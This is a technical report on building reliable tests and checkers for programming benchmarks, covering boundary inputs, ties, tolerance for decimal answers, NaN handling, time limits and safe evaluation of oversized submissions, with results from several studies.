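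The number of tests needed to try every combination grows quickly. With m quantities and five values for each, changing one quantity at a time takes 4m + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 5ᵐ. For six quantities, that is 25 tests against 15,625. A good compromise is to test every pair of values for any two quantities together at least once. For six quantities, 25 well-chosen tests can do this, the same number as changing one quantity at a time.

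*DSpec2Test* (Pinto, Faria and colleagues, 2026) automates boundary-value analysis for programs with formal specifications. The tool divides the legal inputs into classes that require different behaviour. It then sets one variable at a time to a limit and uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions, to choose the other values. For a function that looks up position x in a list, the tool tests the first position, the last position, a list of length one and a longer list.

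The tests caught 93.9 percent of 131 mutants, which are copies of correct programs with one small deliberate change. An existing tool that chooses inputs to run the different branches of the code caught 82.4 percent. Boundary values probably explain only part of the difference, because the new tool also uses the division into classes and generated about four times as many tests.

Very small inputs can also hide an error. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the last position of a value in a sorted list. Their solver produced a one-element list, where the first and last positions are the same. A program that always returns position 0 passes that test but fails when it looks for 5 in [5, 5, 6].

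### Why random tests miss boundaries

The largest-value task from the beginning of the report shows how weak random tests can be. One of its wrong programs starts its running maximum at 0 and therefore mishandles lists of negative numbers. Suppose each random test is a list of ten values, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The program can fail only if all ten are negative, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. Even then, it happens to print the right position if the largest value comes first, as it does one time in ten. A single test therefore exposes the bug with probability

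0.9 / 1024 ≈ 0.00088.

If each test has a 0.00088 chance of exposing a boundary error, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tests exposes it is 1 − (1 − 0.00088)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3,400 tests.

Longer lists make the bug harder to catch. With 100 values per list, the chance that a random test exposes it is below one in 10³⁰. With two values, the chance is one in eight, because both are negative a quarter of the time and the second is larger in half of those cases. A hundred random two-value lists would almost certainly catch the bug.

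Random testing can therefore work well if the designer chooses the distribution with likely mistakes in mind. If one list in ten were all negative, a set of 100 tests would miss the bug less than once in 10,000 times. But the designer has to think of negative lists first. In the olympiad case, a generator that drew each required minimum evenly from a billion values would produce a zero about once in a billion draws.

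### Ways to produce edge inputs

Hand-written tests work well for boundaries that only a careful reader of the task would notice, such as what zero means in a particular rule. But they take time to write, and the people writing them tend to choose ordinary values.

Language models also tend to leave out boundary inputs when they write tests. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions and checked which kinds of argument the tests supplied. Among the tests that ran successfully, those for numerical arguments included a negative value in only 23.8 percent of cases. Tests included an empty string or collection in 38.8 percent of cases where one was possible. The true figures may be higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29 percent of the arguments.

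Tests also missed thresholds that were visible in the code. When simply asked for tests, each of the four models tried the exact threshold value at most half the time, though three of them tried a value above it at least 85 percent of the time. Only the exact value exposes a strict comparison written in place of a non-strict one. When the models first planned their tests and were then shown which small code changes those tests had not detected, coverage of the exact value rose to between 88 and 100 percent.

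Typed mutation starts with a few good inputs and alters them in ways that suit their data types. It might turn [3, 1, 2] into [3, 1], [3, 1, 1, 2] or [3, 0, 2]. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, each new legal input joins the pool and can be altered in turn, so the inputs gradually become less like the originals. The method is fully automatic and takes little compute, but it works poorly when parts of an input depend on one another. Wang and colleagues give the example of ordering jobs so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Changing a single dependency can create a loop, which leaves the task with no right answer.

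A structured generator is a program that builds inputs of a requested size and kind, so its inputs can satisfy such rules from the start. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent write a generator for each contest problem, along with about 20 commands covering small, large and special cases. Each command always produces the same input, which keeps a benchmark repeatable. A generator can also produce a network with a million points, far more than a language model could write out directly.

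Someone still has to decide which special cases a generator should cover. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked a model to describe several plausible wrong programs, work out when each would fail, and write a generator for each situation. For tasks with few possible answers, such as yes or no, the model also wrote a separate generator for each answer, because random inputs might nearly always produce the same one. Combined with ordinary random inputs and small inputs that the model wrote directly, these tests raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by about 11 percentage points over existing test sets.

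Benchmark builders can sensibly write the small, rule-specific cases by hand and use a generator to vary sizes and combinations. The small cases need little storage or computing time. In *Beyond the Verdict*, between 66 and 89 percent of the legal inputs from the trained bug-finding system were under a kilobyte, depending on the set of programs.

### Keeping edge inputs legal

A small mistake can make an input designed to sit at a limit illegal, which causes false rejects. Experts make this mistake too. Wang and colleagues note that a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test case. Every input should therefore pass a validator before it enters the suite, whether a person, a mutation or a generator produced it. Ma and colleagues included this check when training their system to find revealing inputs, scoring an illegal input −1 and a legal input that revealed nothing 0.

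The task statement determines which inputs are legal. If it requires programs to reject page 0, page 0 is a valid test input, and the expected result is an error. If it guarantees that page numbers start from 1, page 0 doesn't belong in the test suite.

Some validators are as simple as `assert n > 0`, but validators can contain boundary errors too. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) describes a system that keeps a machine-written validator only if it accepts all the existing tests for a problem, which are known to be legal. This catches validators that are too strict, but a validator that accepted every input would also pass. Finding a missing limit requires inputs just outside the legal range. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives the example of n = 9 when the rule is 1 ≤ n ≤ 8.

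### Errors that remain after every hidden test has passed

In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how many errors targeted inputs could expose in solutions that had already passed. They gave 30 descriptions of text patterns to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and asked it to write a regular expression, a formula that defines which strings fit a pattern, for each one. Each task had 24 hidden tests, half with strings to accept and half with strings to reject. After each failed attempt, the model saw up to four of the failing strings and tried again. It passed every hidden test on all 30 tasks within six attempts.

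The researchers then ran up to two rounds of tests, each with up to 320 further strings, including very short ones and variations on words in the description. When they found errors in a round, they showed the model up to four of them and allowed one repair. At the end, seven of the 30 solutions (23 percent) still had known errors. Some wrongly accepted the empty string or a single character. Others used a wildcard that allowed extra text around the intended match, or a character class that was too broad.

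More than seven solutions must have been wrong when they first passed. The probes added 80 failing strings, with at most four per round and at most two rounds per task, so the strings came from at least ten tasks.

This rate may not apply to benchmarks in general. The 23 percent comes from 30 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 41 percent. The model had also seen some of the hidden tests while making repairs, which makes it easier to pass them without solving the whole task. The study judged every string by a reference expression, even where the description was unclear. For "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral", it treated a solution that allowed other text around "dog" as too permissive, although many people would read "contains" as allowing it.

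### Where the expected answer comes from

A boundary test needs a trustworthy expected answer, and the reference solution may be wrong at the boundary. For example, the reference solution for the log-parsing task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 wrongly accepts internet addresses in which a two-digit number starts with zero, such as 10.0.0.07. A pattern such as `[0-9][0-9]?` for numbers below 100 makes this mistake, while `[1-9]?[0-9]` avoids it.

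The tests contain no addresses with leading zeros, such as 10.0.0.07. If one is added, its expected result has to come from the instructions, because taking it from the reference would make the checker reject correct submissions.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes the same trap in software that holds back part of a time limit as a reserve. The reserve had to be strictly less than half the limit W, but the code allowed it to reach W/2 rounded down, which is exactly half when W is even. The developers tested the boundary with a limit of 60 seconds, but they took the expected reserve of 30 seconds from the code, so the test passed despite the bug. A reviewer found the bug by checking the original inequality over a range of limits. The corrected code rounds down (W − 1)/2 instead.

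### When to keep away from the threshold

Some benchmarks deliberately avoid boundaries. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a set of mechanics problems in which the ratio that decides the outcome must be at least 5 percent away from the value at which the outcome changes.

The reason is that a small error in an approximate numerical answer can put it in the wrong category. Suppose a structure collapses when the ratio of load to strength exceeds 1, and the reference calculation gives 1.002. A solver that gets 0.998 is off by 0.4 percent, which is within the benchmark's usual tolerance of 1 percent for numerical answers. But the solver would report that the structure stands, and the checker would mark the category wrong. If the true ratio is 1.05, an error of 1 percent can't change the outcome.

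In Python, even `0.1 + 0.2 <= 0.3` is false, because the computer stores the decimals inexactly and the sum comes out slightly above 0.3. A test at that threshold would reject programs that correctly implement the rule with ordinary floating-point numbers.

A benchmark should test the exact boundary when the task defines one correct answer there and a competent solver can be expected to compute it. This is usually the case for whole numbers, list lengths and text, where leaving out the boundary would let wrong programs pass. For measurements, simulations and most decimal calculations, it is safer to keep test inputs a small distance from the boundary. This margin should be wider than the combined error the designer will tolerate in the reference solution and the submission, but no wider than necessary, because a program with a slightly wrong threshold can pass if no test input falls between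 its threshold and the correct one.

Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by restating the task in exact units. If prices are in whole cents instead of decimal euros, a total of exactly 5,000 cents is a fair test of a 50-euro threshold. A task can also use both policies. For example, it can test the number of beams in a structure exactly and leave a margin around the load at which the structure collapses.

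## Ties and tasks with several right answers

On some inputs, two outputs can both look right. A list can have two largest values, a map can have two shortest routes, and two correct programs can round the same decimal differently. The right way to check such outputs depends on the task statement, which may require one particular answer, allow any valid answer, or leave the choice unspecified.

### Three versions of one task

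The position task asks for the position of the largest value in a list, or the first such position if there is a tie. This rule leaves one right answer, so comparing the output with a stored answer is fair. But a program that breaks the rule fails only on tests with a tie, and random tests rarely contain one. If a generator draws ten values evenly from the roughly two billion legal integers, the largest value is tied in about one list in 400 million. If it draws them from 1 to 3, the largest value is tied in 91 percent of lists, and a program that prints the last position instead of the first fails on all of those.

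The order of tied items in a test's input can matter too. Suppose a program must sort players by score and put players with equal scores in alphabetical order. Python's sort keeps tied items in their input order, so a program that sorts by score alone still gives the right output if the tied players are already in alphabetical order. A test can catch the mistake by listing Ben before Ana when their scores are equal.

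If the position task asks for the position of any largest value, both 0 and 1 are right for [7, 7, 1]. A checker that compares the output with a stored 0 will reject correct programs that return 1. A fair checker looks up the submitted position in the list and tests whether it holds the maximum. If it tested only that the position exists, it would also accept 2.

If the statement doesn't mention ties, the expected answer for [7, 7, 1] is 0 only because the reference solution keeps the first maximum it finds. Rejecting 1 would penalise a choice that the statement doesn't rule out, but accepting it would assume that the position of any maximum will do, which the statement doesn't specify either. The input should therefore not count towards the score.

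### Valid answers that fail an exact comparison

Tasks with several right answers are common, making up about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces according to Wang and colleagues. Storing every right answer is rarely practical. For example, 20 jobs that don't depend on one another can be done in 20! valid orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made an early count of problems whose tests reject correct solutions. They ran the tests for CodeContests problems on solutions that the dataset listed as correct. In 35 of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, at least one listed solution failed. Some of these tests demanded one particular output where the problem statement allowed several. Others contained illegal inputs, such as a zero where the statement promised a positive number. The count doesn't separate the two causes or show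 what share of correct solutions failed on each problem. Wang and colleagues have since written a new version of the dataset in which every problem has a suitable checker.

When a checker requires an exact match, a correct program passes only if it happens to choose the same valid answer as the reference. More attempts make a match more likely, so a problem can look hard on the first attempt and much easier after a hundred, even though the model's programs were correct all along.

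A checker can accept a program on one run and reject it on another. Brown and colleagues describe two tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, that involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The human fixes sort the items, but some model-written fixes don't, so their results vary between runs. The passes are false accepts if the task requires an order, and the failures are false rejects if it doesn't. Running the tests several times reveals the variation, but identifying the type of error requires reading the task statement.

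In the recent AtCoder problem ARC191 C, a program is given a whole number N and must find whole numbers A and M such that Aᴺ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M, and no smaller positive power of A does. For N = 3, A = 2 and M = 7 is a correct pair, because 2, 4 and 8 leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1. A = 4 and M = 9 is also correct, because 4, 16 and 64 leave remainders of 4, 7 and 1. But the checker in one version of the problem compared each submission with a single stored pair, so it would reject other correct pairs.

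In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) rechecked AI-written solutions to ARC191 C and eight other problems with faulty checkers or test data. Two language models separately wrote new checkers from the problem statements alone. On ARC191 C, the share of attempts counted as solved rose by 21 percentage points. The problem's visible tests also contained a data error, so the exact comparison may not account for the whole increase. After Gomez updated some stale results, the two models' checkers gave the same verdict on all 422 disputed outputs that both could judge.

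A property checker for this problem must test both conditions. If it tested only that Aᴺ leaves a remainder of 1, it would accept A = 1 for every N. The checker can rule out smaller powers without trying them all, which would take too long when N is large. The exponents that give a remainder of 1 are exactly the multiples of the smallest such exponent, so the checker only has to try N divided by each of its prime factors. For N = 12, those exponents are 6 and 4.

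### A property checker for shortest paths

Shortest-path tasks need more tests. In his tutorial, Zlobober builds a checker for a longest-path task, and the same design works here with small changes. Suppose a map has five towns and six two-way roads:

| Road | 1–2 | 2–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 2–3 | 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A program must print the length of a shortest route from town 1 to town 4, followed by the route. Two routes, 1–2–4 and 1–3–4, have the shortest length, which is 5. In the checker below, `length` stores each road in both directions and `best` is the length of the reference solution's route.

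```
def check(claimed, path):
    if len(path) < 2 or any(v not in towns for v in path):
        return "reject"
    if path[0] != start or path[-1] != end:
        return "reject"
    total = 0
    for u, v in zip(path, path[1:]):
        if (u, v) not in length:
            return "reject"
        total += length[u, v]
    if claimed != total or total > best:
        return "reject"
    if total < best:
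        return "investigate"
    return "accept"
```

Each wrong output in the next table fails exactly one test, so a checker without that test would accept it.

| Missing test | Claimed length | Route | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 5 | 1–5 | The route ends in the wrong town |
| Legal edges | 5 | 1–5–4 | No road joins 5 and 4 |
| Claimed length | 7 | 1–2–4 | The route's length is 5 |
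| Optimality | 6 | 1–2–3–4 | A shorter route exists |

The legal-edges row depends on how the checker looks up a road that doesn't exist. The C++ map type in Zlobober's code returns 0 for a missing entry, so the nonexistent road from 5 to 4 leaves the total at 5. In Python, the same lookup would crash the checker.

The checker has to compute the length from the route itself. If it only compared the claimed length with the stored one, it would accept a claimed length of 5 with the route 1–2–3–4, whose real length is 6.

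Zlobober's version also rejects a path that visits a point twice. A longest-path task needs this test because going round a loop would otherwise increase the total. In a shortest-path task where every road has a positive length, the optimality test already rejects loops because they make the route longer. If roads can have length 0, a loop may add no length, so the problem statement has to specify whether loops are allowed.

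The tutorial also recommends setting a permitted range for every number the checker reads. If a submission gives −5 as the number of points on its path, a loop that reads that many points does nothing, and the checker treats the path as empty. A point number that doesn't exist in the graph can crash the checker, which leaves the submission without a proper verdict.

### Where the best value comes from

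The optimality test depends on `best` being optimal. Zlobober passes the jury's path through the same function as the contestant's, which confirms that the jury's path is legal and its value is correct, but not that it is the best path. If the reference solution had found only a path of length 6, the checker would accept other paths of length 6 until a submission found one of length 5. The "investigate" result would then alert the setters. A checker that only required equal lengths would reject the shorter path.

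Gomez reports an error of this kind in another AtCoder problem, ARC190 A, which accepts any sequence of minimum cost. The stored answer was not optimal, and the checker required an exact match to it, so a program that gave an optimal answer would fail.

For shortest paths, designers can confirm the shortest length without trusting the reference solution. They give each town a number so that the numbers at the two ends of any road differ by no more than the road's length. On the example map, the numbers 0, 2, 4, 5 and 5 work for towns 1 to 5. Town 1 has the number 0 and town 4 has 5, and each road changes the number by at most its length, so every route between them is at least 5 long. A route of length 5 is therefore optimal. Checking the six roads takes six subtractions, however many routes the map contains.

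### How much numerical error to allow

Problems with decimal answers also have several acceptable outputs, since correct programs can differ in the last digits. Wang and colleagues provide ready-made checkers with tolerances of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, which accept a value if either its absolute or its relative error is within the tolerance. For a right answer a and tolerance ε, the permitted difference is ε times the larger of 1 and |a|.

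An absolute or relative tolerance can reject correct answers if used alone. Near 10¹², neighbouring values in the usual 64-bit format are about 0.00012 apart, so an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would reject a program whose result differs by a single rounding step. With only a relative tolerance, the allowed error is zero when the right answer is 0, so a program that gets 10⁻¹⁷ through rounding would fail.

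Accepting answers within either an absolute or a relative tolerance avoids both problems, but it is lenient when the correct answer is small. If the correct answer is a probability of 0.00003 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁴, a program that always prints 0 will pass. A relative tolerance alone would reject it, as would a test input whose correct answer is a larger probability.

A loose tolerance can also let a wrong formula pass. Suppose a task asks for a standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, and a program uses n. For large n, its result is too small by a fraction of about 1/(2n). With 10,000 values, the relative error is 0.00005, which passes at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. With five values, the result is nearly 11 percent too small and fails at any sensible tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would catch the mistake with 10,000 values, but not with a million.

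Adding a short list is safer than tightening the tolerance until correct programs start to fail. Designers can choose the tolerance by running several correct solutions and some plausible wrong ones, then looking for a value that separates the two groups on at least some inputs. They may not need a tolerance where exact arithmetic is possible.

### Not-a-number values

Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number" (NaN), for undefined results. A program can produce it by accident. For example, when a program computes the area of an almost flat triangle from its side lengths, rounding can make the quantity under the square root slightly negative. In C++, the program will then typically print "nan".

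Comparisons such as "less than" and "greater than" are always false when one of the values is NaN. Two rules that are equivalent for ordinary numbers therefore treat it differently:

```
# Accepts NaN
if abs(s - a) > eps:
    return "reject"
return "accept"

# Rejects NaN
if abs(s - a) <= eps:
    return "accept"
return "reject"
```

If the submitted value s is NaN, the error is also NaN, so it counts as neither above the limit nor within it. A checker that rejects only errors above the limit therefore accepts s, while a checker that accepts only errors within the limit rejects it.

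The second rule can still fail if the checker first combines several errors. Python's `max` keeps its current value unless it finds a larger one, and NaN never counts as larger, so `max(0.0, NaN)` returns 0.0 and the checker accepts the answer. The checker should test each error separately.

A related problem is that some checkers accept an infinite value whatever the right answer is. They multiply the relative tolerance by the larger of the submitted value and the right answer, so an infinite submission makes both the error and the permitted error infinite, and the check passes. Shortest-path programs often start with an infinite distance and replace it when they find a route, so one with a bug may print "inf".

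The simplest defence is to reject NaN and infinite values before computing any error, unless the task allows them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) does this in a grader for olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers.

### When the statement leaves the answer open

When an accepted program fails a new test, the program may be wrong or the task statement may be incomplete. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases by hand in *DatalogBench*. Their benchmark has 136 tasks in Datalog, a language whose programs are sets of rules for deriving new facts from given ones. The checker accepts a program only if it derives exactly the same facts as the reference solution.

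For 58 tasks that had only one test input each, the team generated 499 more. They then reran all 3,434 programs that the checker had accepted on those tasks, and 116 of them failed. The team inspected the failures and sorted them into three groups:

| Finding | Programs |
|---|---|
| The program was wrong | 6 |
| The statement did not define the right output | 65 |
| The statement had two readings | 45 |

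About 95 percent of the failures therefore gave no good reason to reject the program. Counting all 116 as wrong would suggest that 3.4 percent of the accepted programs were false accepts, but the six clear errors make up only 0.2 percent. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the new inputs can't have exposed every mistake. Counting only the six lowers a model's average score by at most 1.0 point, compared with up to 2.5 points for all 116. All six wrong programs came from DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode off, so counting only those would not change the other models' scores.

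A validator would not have prevented these disputes. The team had already checked the new inputs against the limits in the task statements, but an input can meet those limits and still have no settled answer. Suppose a task asks for every town that can be reached from town A by one-way roads, without saying whether A itself counts. Both readings include A if some route leads back to it, so they give different answers only when no such route exists. A benchmark whose only test has a route back to A would never reveal the ambiguity.

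People who know the reference solution can easily overlook such gaps, because they already know which reading it follows. Li and colleagues asked three outside reviewers to read 24 of the DatalogBench statements without seeing the reference solutions. All three considered 11 of the statements self-contained. For each of another 11, at least one reviewer thought the statement did not determine the answer. The reviewers also read six statements from which the team had secretly removed a key sentence. Two reviewers noticed the gap in all six, but the third noticed it in only three, so a single reviewer is not enough.

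### Choosing a remedy

Designers can add a rule to the statement, write a property checker or remove the disputed input.

Adding a rule such as "print the smallest position" keeps the checker simple, and it works well when following the rule takes little extra effort. But a rule can make a task harder in ways the designers didn't intend. If a shortest-path task required the route that comes first in numerical order, a program that finds shortest routes correctly could fail because it lacks a tie-breaking step. It would also be unfair to apply a new rule to old submissions, whose authors never saw it.

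A property checker doesn't change the task and can regrade old submissions, so it is usually the best choice when the problem statement allows any valid answer. However, it requires extra code, which can have bugs. Wang and colleagues found that property checkers written by language models reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones, although a second round of review can repair some of the faulty checkers.

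Removing inputs is the easiest remedy to automate. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a generated input only if two reference solutions print the same output for it. This removes many inputs with several right answers or rounding differences, but agreement doesn't prove that the answer is unique. If a map has two shortest routes and each reference solution is equally likely to print either, they will agree half the time. When they do, the input stays in the suite, and an exact comparison will reject every correct program that prints the other route.

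The filter can also remove good tests. If the statement has a tie-breaking rule and one of the two reference solutions ignores it, the solutions will disagree on exactly the inputs that expose the mistake. Designers should read the statement before they discard an input. If the statement allows only one answer, they should correct the faulty reference solution and keep the test.

When a task statement really does allow several answers, removing the affected input is the right remedy for existing submissions, as long as the designers remove it for every model and recompute all the scores. They can then clarify the statement for future submissions, though this isn't always possible. Li and colleagues dropped three tasks from DatalogBench because they could not make the answers definite without describing the reference program.

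## Oversized inputs and limits enforced before execution

A program can handle every boundary and tie correctly and still be too slow for the largest inputs a task allows, like the all-pairs program for the position task. A submission can also be so large, or represent something so large, that the checker runs out of time or memory before it reaches a verdict.

Incorrect programs are often too slow. Among incorrect programs for contest problems, He et al. found that 14.9 percent of those written by people exceeded the time limit, compared with 30.0 percent of those written by three language models from 2024. Programs that are nearly right are often too slow as well. The training data for *Beyond the Verdict* includes 7,950 model-written programs that scored between 76 and 99 out of 100, and 39 percent of them exceeded the time limit on at least one test.

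### Inputs that bring out the slow case

The cow problem from the USA Computing Olympiad shows why size alone is not enough. The slow part of the accepted program was a leftover loop over the groups of cows with the same strategy, which amounts to this:

```
for size in group_sizes:
    for i in range(size * size):
        t += i
```

The number of steps is the sum of the squares of the group sizes. If 200,000 cows form 100 equal groups, the loop takes 100 × 2,000², or 400 million, steps and finishes in under half a second at a billion steps a second. The input that broke the program put all 200,000 cows in one group, which takes a hundred times as many steps (4 × 10¹⁰).

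The AI system that found the weakness first looked for wrong answers. It compared the program with a brute-force solution on small random cases, 2,000 at a time, and found no difference. It then turned to running time, noticed the loop and built an input with every cow in one group. The right answer for this input is easy to confirm because cows with the same strategy always tie, so the count the problem asks for is zero. The input file is about 1.2 megabytes, but a four-line script can print it, so a benchmark can store the script instead.

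He and colleagues describe a similar trap involving trees. A tree here is a set of nodes in which every node except one, the root, is joined to a parent by an edge with a given length. A solution must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A naive program walks up from each node to the root, adding the edge lengths, so its running time depends on how deep the tree is.

Suppose the tree has 200,000 nodes, and a generator gives each new node a random parent from the earlier ones. The average node is about 12 edges from the root, so the naive program takes about 2.4 million steps and finishes at once. If each node's parent is instead the previous node, the tree is a single chain with an average depth of about 100,000, and the same program takes about 20 billion steps. A good program visits parents before their children and adds one to the parent's distance to get each child's,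 which takes 199,999 additions for a tree of any shape.

A chain can also crash a recursive program, in which a function calls itself once for each level of the tree. Python allows about 1,000 nested calls by default, so a designer who adds a chain should check that the reference solution runs on it without crashing.

Many slow programs have a bad case of this kind. One way to sort a list is to split it around its first element and then sort the two parts in the same way. This is fast on a shuffled list, but if the list is 200,000 different numbers already in order, one part is always empty and the program makes about 20 billion comparisons. To find such inputs, a designer can ask which step of a plausible program could repeat most often, then build an input that makes it do so.

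Generated inputs let tests catch many more wrong programs on hard problems. He et al. tested programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, with different parts of their test suite. On the most difficult problems, only 8 percent of the programs that passed the short, directly written tests were correct. Adding inputs from generator programs raised the share to 48 percent, and adding inputs aimed at particular wrong or slow programs raised it to 56 percent. In all three cases, the tests accepted 95 percent of the correct programs. The generated inputs were more varied as well as larger, so size explains only part of the gain.

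Language models are worse at writing tests that expose slow programs than tests that expose wrong answers. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scored tests from 15 models separately for each kind of fault in the target program. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 on programs that gave wrong answers and 20.9 on programs that were too slow, and the other 14 models also scored lower on the slow programs. This may be partly because a slow program often fails only on an input too long for a model to write out, so the model has to work out the worst case and write a generator for it.

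### Setting the time limit

Suppose the slowest program that should pass takes g seconds on the hardest test, and the fastest program that should time out takes b seconds. The time limit has to lie between g and b, with room on both sides for differences between machines and between runs. Under the default Kattis rule described earlier, the limit must be at least 2g and b must be at least 1.5 times the limit, so b must be at least 3g. If b is smaller than that, the setters need other test inputs or a different task.

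Larger inputs widen the gap when the two running times grow at different rates. In this invented example, the good program's time grows in proportion to the length of the list, and the slow program's time grows with the square of the length:

| Length of list | Good program | Slow program | Ratio | Lowest limit, in whole seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.05 s | 0.4 s | 8 | 1 s |
| 200,000 | 0.5 s | 40 s | 80 | 1 s |

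The slow program easily passes with 20,000 numbers, because the rule doesn't allow a time limit under one second, but it is far too slow for 200,000. Setters will notice that the shorter list is too short only if they test it with a slow program, which is one reason to collect sample submissions that are too slow.

When two programs' growth rates are close, longer inputs do little to separate them. If one program takes n log₂ n steps and another takes n (log₂ n)² steps, the ratio between them is log₂ n. That is 11 for a list of 2,000 and 18 for a list of 200,000, so making the list a hundred times longer widens the gap by a factor of 1.6. Differences in coding style can affect running time more than that. A designer should usually let both programs pass, because a limit tight enough to reject the slower method would also reject clumsy versions of the faster one.

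The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. A C++ program can carry out a billion simple steps in about a second, while Python may need half a minute or more. A time limit based on C++ solutions can reject good Python submissions, and one generous enough for Python can let slow C++ programs through. Designers should time their sample solutions in the same language and on the same machine as the submissions.

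A program's running time also varies between runs on the same machine, especially if other jobs share it. If a correct program has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the time limit on each of 50 large tests, and these chances are independent, it has a 39 percent chance of failing at least one. *Beyond the Verdict* judged the accepted programs in its benchmark several times to catch verdicts that changed between runs. Repeated judging is sensible for any program whose running time is close to the limit.

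### Counting work instead of seconds

A time limit works badly when the acceptable and unacceptable times overlap. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, describe an example from software security. They had AI agents write tests for programming tasks taken from real projects, then compared the tests' verdicts with the results of actual attacks wherever the generated tests and the developers' own tests disagreed. Of 635 secure solutions, the generated tests wrongly rejected 18, or 2.8 percent. (The paper calls these false positives; they are false rejects in the terms used here.)

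Nine of the 18 errors came from time or memory thresholds, all on three tasks about denial of service, an attack in which an input makes a program use up the machine's resources. The thresholds were so unreliable that the project's own fix failed the tests on some runs. According to the researchers, these errors would disappear if the tests checked that the program refuses the input or does a limited amount of work. Without these nine errors, the rate of wrong rejections would have been 1.4 percent.

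The amount of work is a better measure here than seconds because it depends only on the program and its input, not on the machine or whatever else the machine is doing. Another task in the same collection shows how a test can measure work. It uses markdownify, a tool that converts web pages to a plain-text format. A level-three heading, tagged `<h3>`, becomes a line that starts with three # signs. The faulty version took the number straight from the tag, so a heading tagged `<h10000000>` produced 20 million characters of output. A tag with the number two billion used up a gigabyte of memory, although the input was only about 30 bytes long.

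The generated tests for this task check the length of the output rather than the running time. They convert headings with huge numbers and require the output to be shorter than 1,000 characters. A good solution prints at most a few dozen characters and the faulty one prints millions, so the verdict is the same on any machine. The tests accepted four AI-written solutions that treated such headings as ordinary text. The developers' own test rejected all four because it required `<h10>` to produce the same output as `<h6>`, which is how the original fix happened to work.

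A checker can count other kinds of work similarly. If a submitted sorting function has to call the checker to compare two items, the checker can count the calls. If a program must find a hidden number by guessing, the checker can count the guesses. Counting the steps of an arbitrary program is harder and requires special tools, and even then some steps take longer than others. For ordinary contest problems, a time limit is good enough if it is well above the running time of efficient solutions and well below that of slow ones.

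### Short submissions that stand for huge numbers

The heading example is a small input that demands a lot of work from a program. A submission can make the same demand of a checker without any ill intent. Suppose a task asks for the last digit of 9 to the power 9⁹ and lets a model answer with a Python expression. A model might submit this:

```
9**9**9 % 10
```

The expression `9**9**9 % 10` is correct and gives 9. The two stars mean "to the power of", and the percent sign gives the remainder after division. But Python computes the powers first, starting from the right, so it computes 9⁹, which is 387,420,489, and then tries to raise 9 to that power. The resulting number has 369,693,100 digits. It would take about 154 megabytes to store and 370 megabytes to write out as text, and computing it could occupy the checker for many minutes. The submission could have used `pow(9, 9**9, 10)`, which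 avoids building this number by keeping only the remainder at each step.

The troublesome part, 9\*\*9\*\*9, is only seven characters long. Adding one character gives 9\*\*9\*\*99, a number with about 3 × 10⁹⁴ digits, which no computer could store. A limit on submission length is therefore not enough. A checker needs several limits, and it should apply as many as possible before it evaluates anything.

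A good order is as follows:

1. Measure the length of the submission and refuse it if it is over the limit.
2. Read it with a restricted parser, a program that works out the structure of the text without carrying out any of the operations in it.
3. Compare each operation with a list of permitted ones.
4. Estimate the size of each result before computing it, and refuse the submission if any estimate is too large.
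5. Evaluate the expression in a separate process, under limits on time and memory.
6. Accept the submission only if the evaluation finished and the result is right.

The steps are ordered so that each protects the ones after it. The length check comes before the parser because parsing a gigabyte of text can itself exhaust the memory. The size estimate has to come after the parser, which determines which numbers belong to which operation.

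### Limits on length and form

Suitable length limits depend on the kind of submission. For whole programs, the Kattis format gives typical limits of 128 kibibytes for source code and 8 mebibytes for output. The output limit applies while the program runs, but it also protects the checker. Without it, a program stuck in a printing loop could fill the disk before its time ran out, and the checker would have to read all that output.

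For short answers, the limits can be much tighter. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how often language models deliver a final answer to school-level mathematics problems within a fixed amount of output. Its parser rejects any answer longer than 512 characters. It accepts whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, but does not evaluate expressions. It would therefore reject 9\*\*9\*\*9 at the second step in the list, and the checker would never have to estimate the number's size.

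The parser also rejects exponents above 1,000 or below −1,000 in scientific notation, which keeps accepted numbers to a size the checker can handle easily. The parser does no arithmetic, but the checker compares answers as exact fractions, so `1e999999999` would become a 1 followed by 999,999,999 zeros. The parser also rejects fractions with a zero denominator because they would cause an error in the comparison.

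Refusing all arithmetic is the safest choice when every right answer is a plain number. When the natural answer may be an expression like 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 or 20!/5!, the designer can permit a few operations, such as addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers with whole-number exponents. The checker should refuse any operation not on this list. A list of forbidden operations is less reliable because it protects only against the problems its author thought of.

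### Estimating size before computing

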